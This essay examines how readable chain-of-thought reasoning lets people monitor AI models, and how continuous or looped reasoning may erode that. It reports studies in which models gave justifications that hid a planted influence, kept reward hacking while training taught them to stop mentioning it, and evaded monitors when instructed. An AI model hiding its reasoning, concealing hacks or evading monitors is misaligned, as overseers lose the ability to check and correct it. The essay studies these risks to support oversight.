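*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, whose 41 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, gives two reasons why written reasoning can reveal what a model is doing. First, models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, though training could remove this tendency. Second, on hard enough tasks they have to write it out, because an ordinary transformer can carry out a long series of dependent steps only by way of the text. People can usually understand that text because the model learned to write from human language.

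Continuous thoughts remove the second reason. When a 12-layer GPT-2 writes out its steps, at most 12 consecutive layers of computation separate one readable token from the next. Running the layers twice for each token raises that limit to 24. With Coconut's six continuous thoughts, the model makes seven passes, or 84 layers, before it produces a word, and a developer could add more thoughts.

Korbak and colleagues cite Coconut and the looped model Huginn, and warn that such models "might not need to verbalize any of their thoughts". They want researchers to find out how much each architecture obscures a model's reasoning, and whether hybrid designs could keep part of it readable. They also worry about ordinary models, whose reasoning could drift away from clear English under heavy reinforcement learning or become less honest if developers grade the reasoning itself during training.

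They ask developers to do three things:

- Develop standard tests of how well monitors can use a model's reasoning.
- Publish the results in the model's system card.
- Take the results into account when deciding whether to train or release a model. A developer might return to an earlier version if the reasoning has become less informative, or explain in the system card why it chose an architecture without readable reasoning.

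These are recommendations, and the paper accepts that a large gain in safety could justify a small loss of visibility. In Europe, according to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, the EU's code of practice makes the reporting a formal filing to the EU's AI Office.

### What the text can leave out

The main objection to relying on written reasoning is that it may leave out what determined the answer. Two developers published evidence of this in 2026.

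Some of OpenAI's tests of Astra plant an influence, such as a hint, and check whether it changes the model's answers. A second model, the monitor, then reads Astra's reasoning and judges whether the influence had an effect. The score is the share of real effects that the monitor detects multiplied by the share of unaffected answers that it correctly clears. For example, 80% and 90% would give 0.72. A monitor that flagged everything would score zero because it would clear nothing.

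On average across these and other tests, Astra's reasoning was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning. Much of the gap came from Astra writing very little or nothing. But in two tests, including one about patients' opinions in health questions, the gap remained even when both models wrote at length. The planted influence shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of that influence. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Astra because the monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol, which may be better at interpreting its own style of reasoning.

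Google's evidence concerns reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. Google analyzed a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's reasoning. These are the changes over the course of training:

| Measure | Change |
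|---|---|
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run without this pressure, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that training on the reasoning can make a model stop mentioning its misbehavior without stopping the misbehavior itself. Even under the pressure, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks in its reasoning, so the reasoning remained useful to a monitor.

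### When a task is too hard to do silently

Korbak and colleagues' point about hard tasks partly addresses this objection. A patient's opinion can sway a model's answer without any intermediate steps, so the model doesn't need to write about it. But the model would probably need the text as working memory to plan a long and complicated deception.

OpenAI tested this with mathematics problems that take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra had to work on them without being noticed, but a monitor with access to its reasoning and actions detected it every time. In other tests that didn't require such long reasoning, Astra evaded monitors more often than GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI instructed it to. The reply therefore holds for hard tasks, but which tasks are hard depends on the model.

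That threshold is rising quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how difficult a competition problem Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol can each solve half the time without writing any reasoning. Expressed as a length of time, the difficulty was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

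Astra is also better at controlling what its reasoning looks like. OpenAI gave models instructions about their reasoning text, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was around 1,000 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. Six months earlier, OpenAI had published a post titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The ability to follow such instructions makes the text less trustworthy as evidence, though it doesn't show that a model hides anything.

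These changes don't require continuous thoughts. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models can do more without written reasoning if their base model is better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. It concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reaches a similar view from the institute's own testing, reporting that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

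### Do any leading models reason in vectors?

In their published documents, the developers don't describe a leading model that replaces its written reasoning with continuous thoughts. OpenAI's reasoning models produce a long chain of thought before they respond, according to its system card. AISI could generally understand Astra's chain of thought, although it was more compressed than earlier models' and contained more phrases with unclear meaning.

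The closest case is Astra, which reportedly uses looped layers. The Information first reported this in *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher and one of Korbak's co-authors, said that if true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) notes that Pachocki did not deny it. But if Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, as Pachocki said, Astra resembles the 24-layer case above more than the 84-layer one and still has to write down long reasoning.

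It's unclear whether looping made Astra harder to monitor. Raschka sees no evidence that it did, and thinks Astra writes less because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. GPT-5.6 Luna, for instance, needed 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, but nobody concluded that Sol was harder to interpret.

OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. But that statement doesn't cover Astra's greater ability to solve problems without writing, which one would expect looping to improve. OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes improve this ability, so looping may well have contributed to it.

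### What developers have promised

In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues wrote in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that monitoring the chain of thought was an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. When OpenAI released Astra that September, the company acknowledged in its *Safety overview* that this monitoring had become harder and described preserving it as "a core goal of the research program".

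In the system card, OpenAI goes further and says it will not accept further losses in monitoring beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that its models' good behavior carries over to new situations. This commitment is real but loose, because the card doesn't say where the limit is and allows OpenAI to replace written reasoning with other methods, such as monitoring a model's internal activity. Two months later, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Because OpenAI hasn't published the limit, outsiders can't tell how close this change came to it.

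The industry as a whole has promised less. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests that developers might forgo a slight gain in capability that would make the reasoning much harder to read, but it calls this one consideration among many and does not promise to keep models reasoning in words. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) says that both OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing moving beyond chain-of-thought monitoring.

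### Could better tools replace readable text?

If researchers could reliably translate a model's internal activity into words, it would matter much less whether the model wrote its reasoning down. Jack Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team is finding such translation tractable but doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

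*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) also considers training a second model to translate reasoning that people can't read. The translation would be hard to check. Written reasoning is at least the same text that the model goes on to use, while a translation can be fluent and wrong, as with the oracle that described CODI's thoughts. Researchers can currently compare a tool's output with what the model writes. If the model wrote nothing, they would depend more on the tool and could no longer make that comparison.

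The tools are therefore more useful alongside written reasoning than as a replacement for it. They might catch influences that the text leaves out, and researchers can test them against the text. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary from September 2026, argues that OpenAI has no promising backup if chain-of-thought monitoring fails, although the company is investing in other methods.

Another option is to make the text more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning helps predict its output. The training doesn't involve a monitor, which reduces the risk of teaching the model to satisfy one. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative in different ways, and monitoring improved for all three. However, the paper does not establish how well the gains survive further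 training, or whether they last as models get better at reasoning without text.

### What a developer would gain by switching

Latent reasoning is attractive because it can be faster and cheaper. The latent model LOTUS matched written reasoning on grade-school mathematics in less than half the reasoning time. Hashim points out that looping also has commercial value because it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. A developer serving millions of people would save money on every request.

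But developers are also making models faster while still having them reason in words. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 72.6% on a test of computer use at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the improvement came from architecture.

On present evidence, the gains from a full switch to continuous thoughts would not justify the loss of oversight. The gains are unproven in large models and on long, open-ended tasks, while the loss would be immediate. It would be greatest for agents that work unsupervised for hours, because that is where a monitor has the most to read and people have the least time to check each action.

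A developer might see this trade-off differently if a latent method worked much better at scale. The developer would keep the savings, but other people would bear some of the harm from misbehavior that nobody caught. Competitors would also face pressure to follow, which is presumably why Pachocki has warned against a race into unmonitorability. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI that people can't monitor undermines accountability. If an agent broke into another company's systems, for example, investigators could still reconstruct what it did, but they would have much more trouble finding out whether it knew this wasn't allowed.
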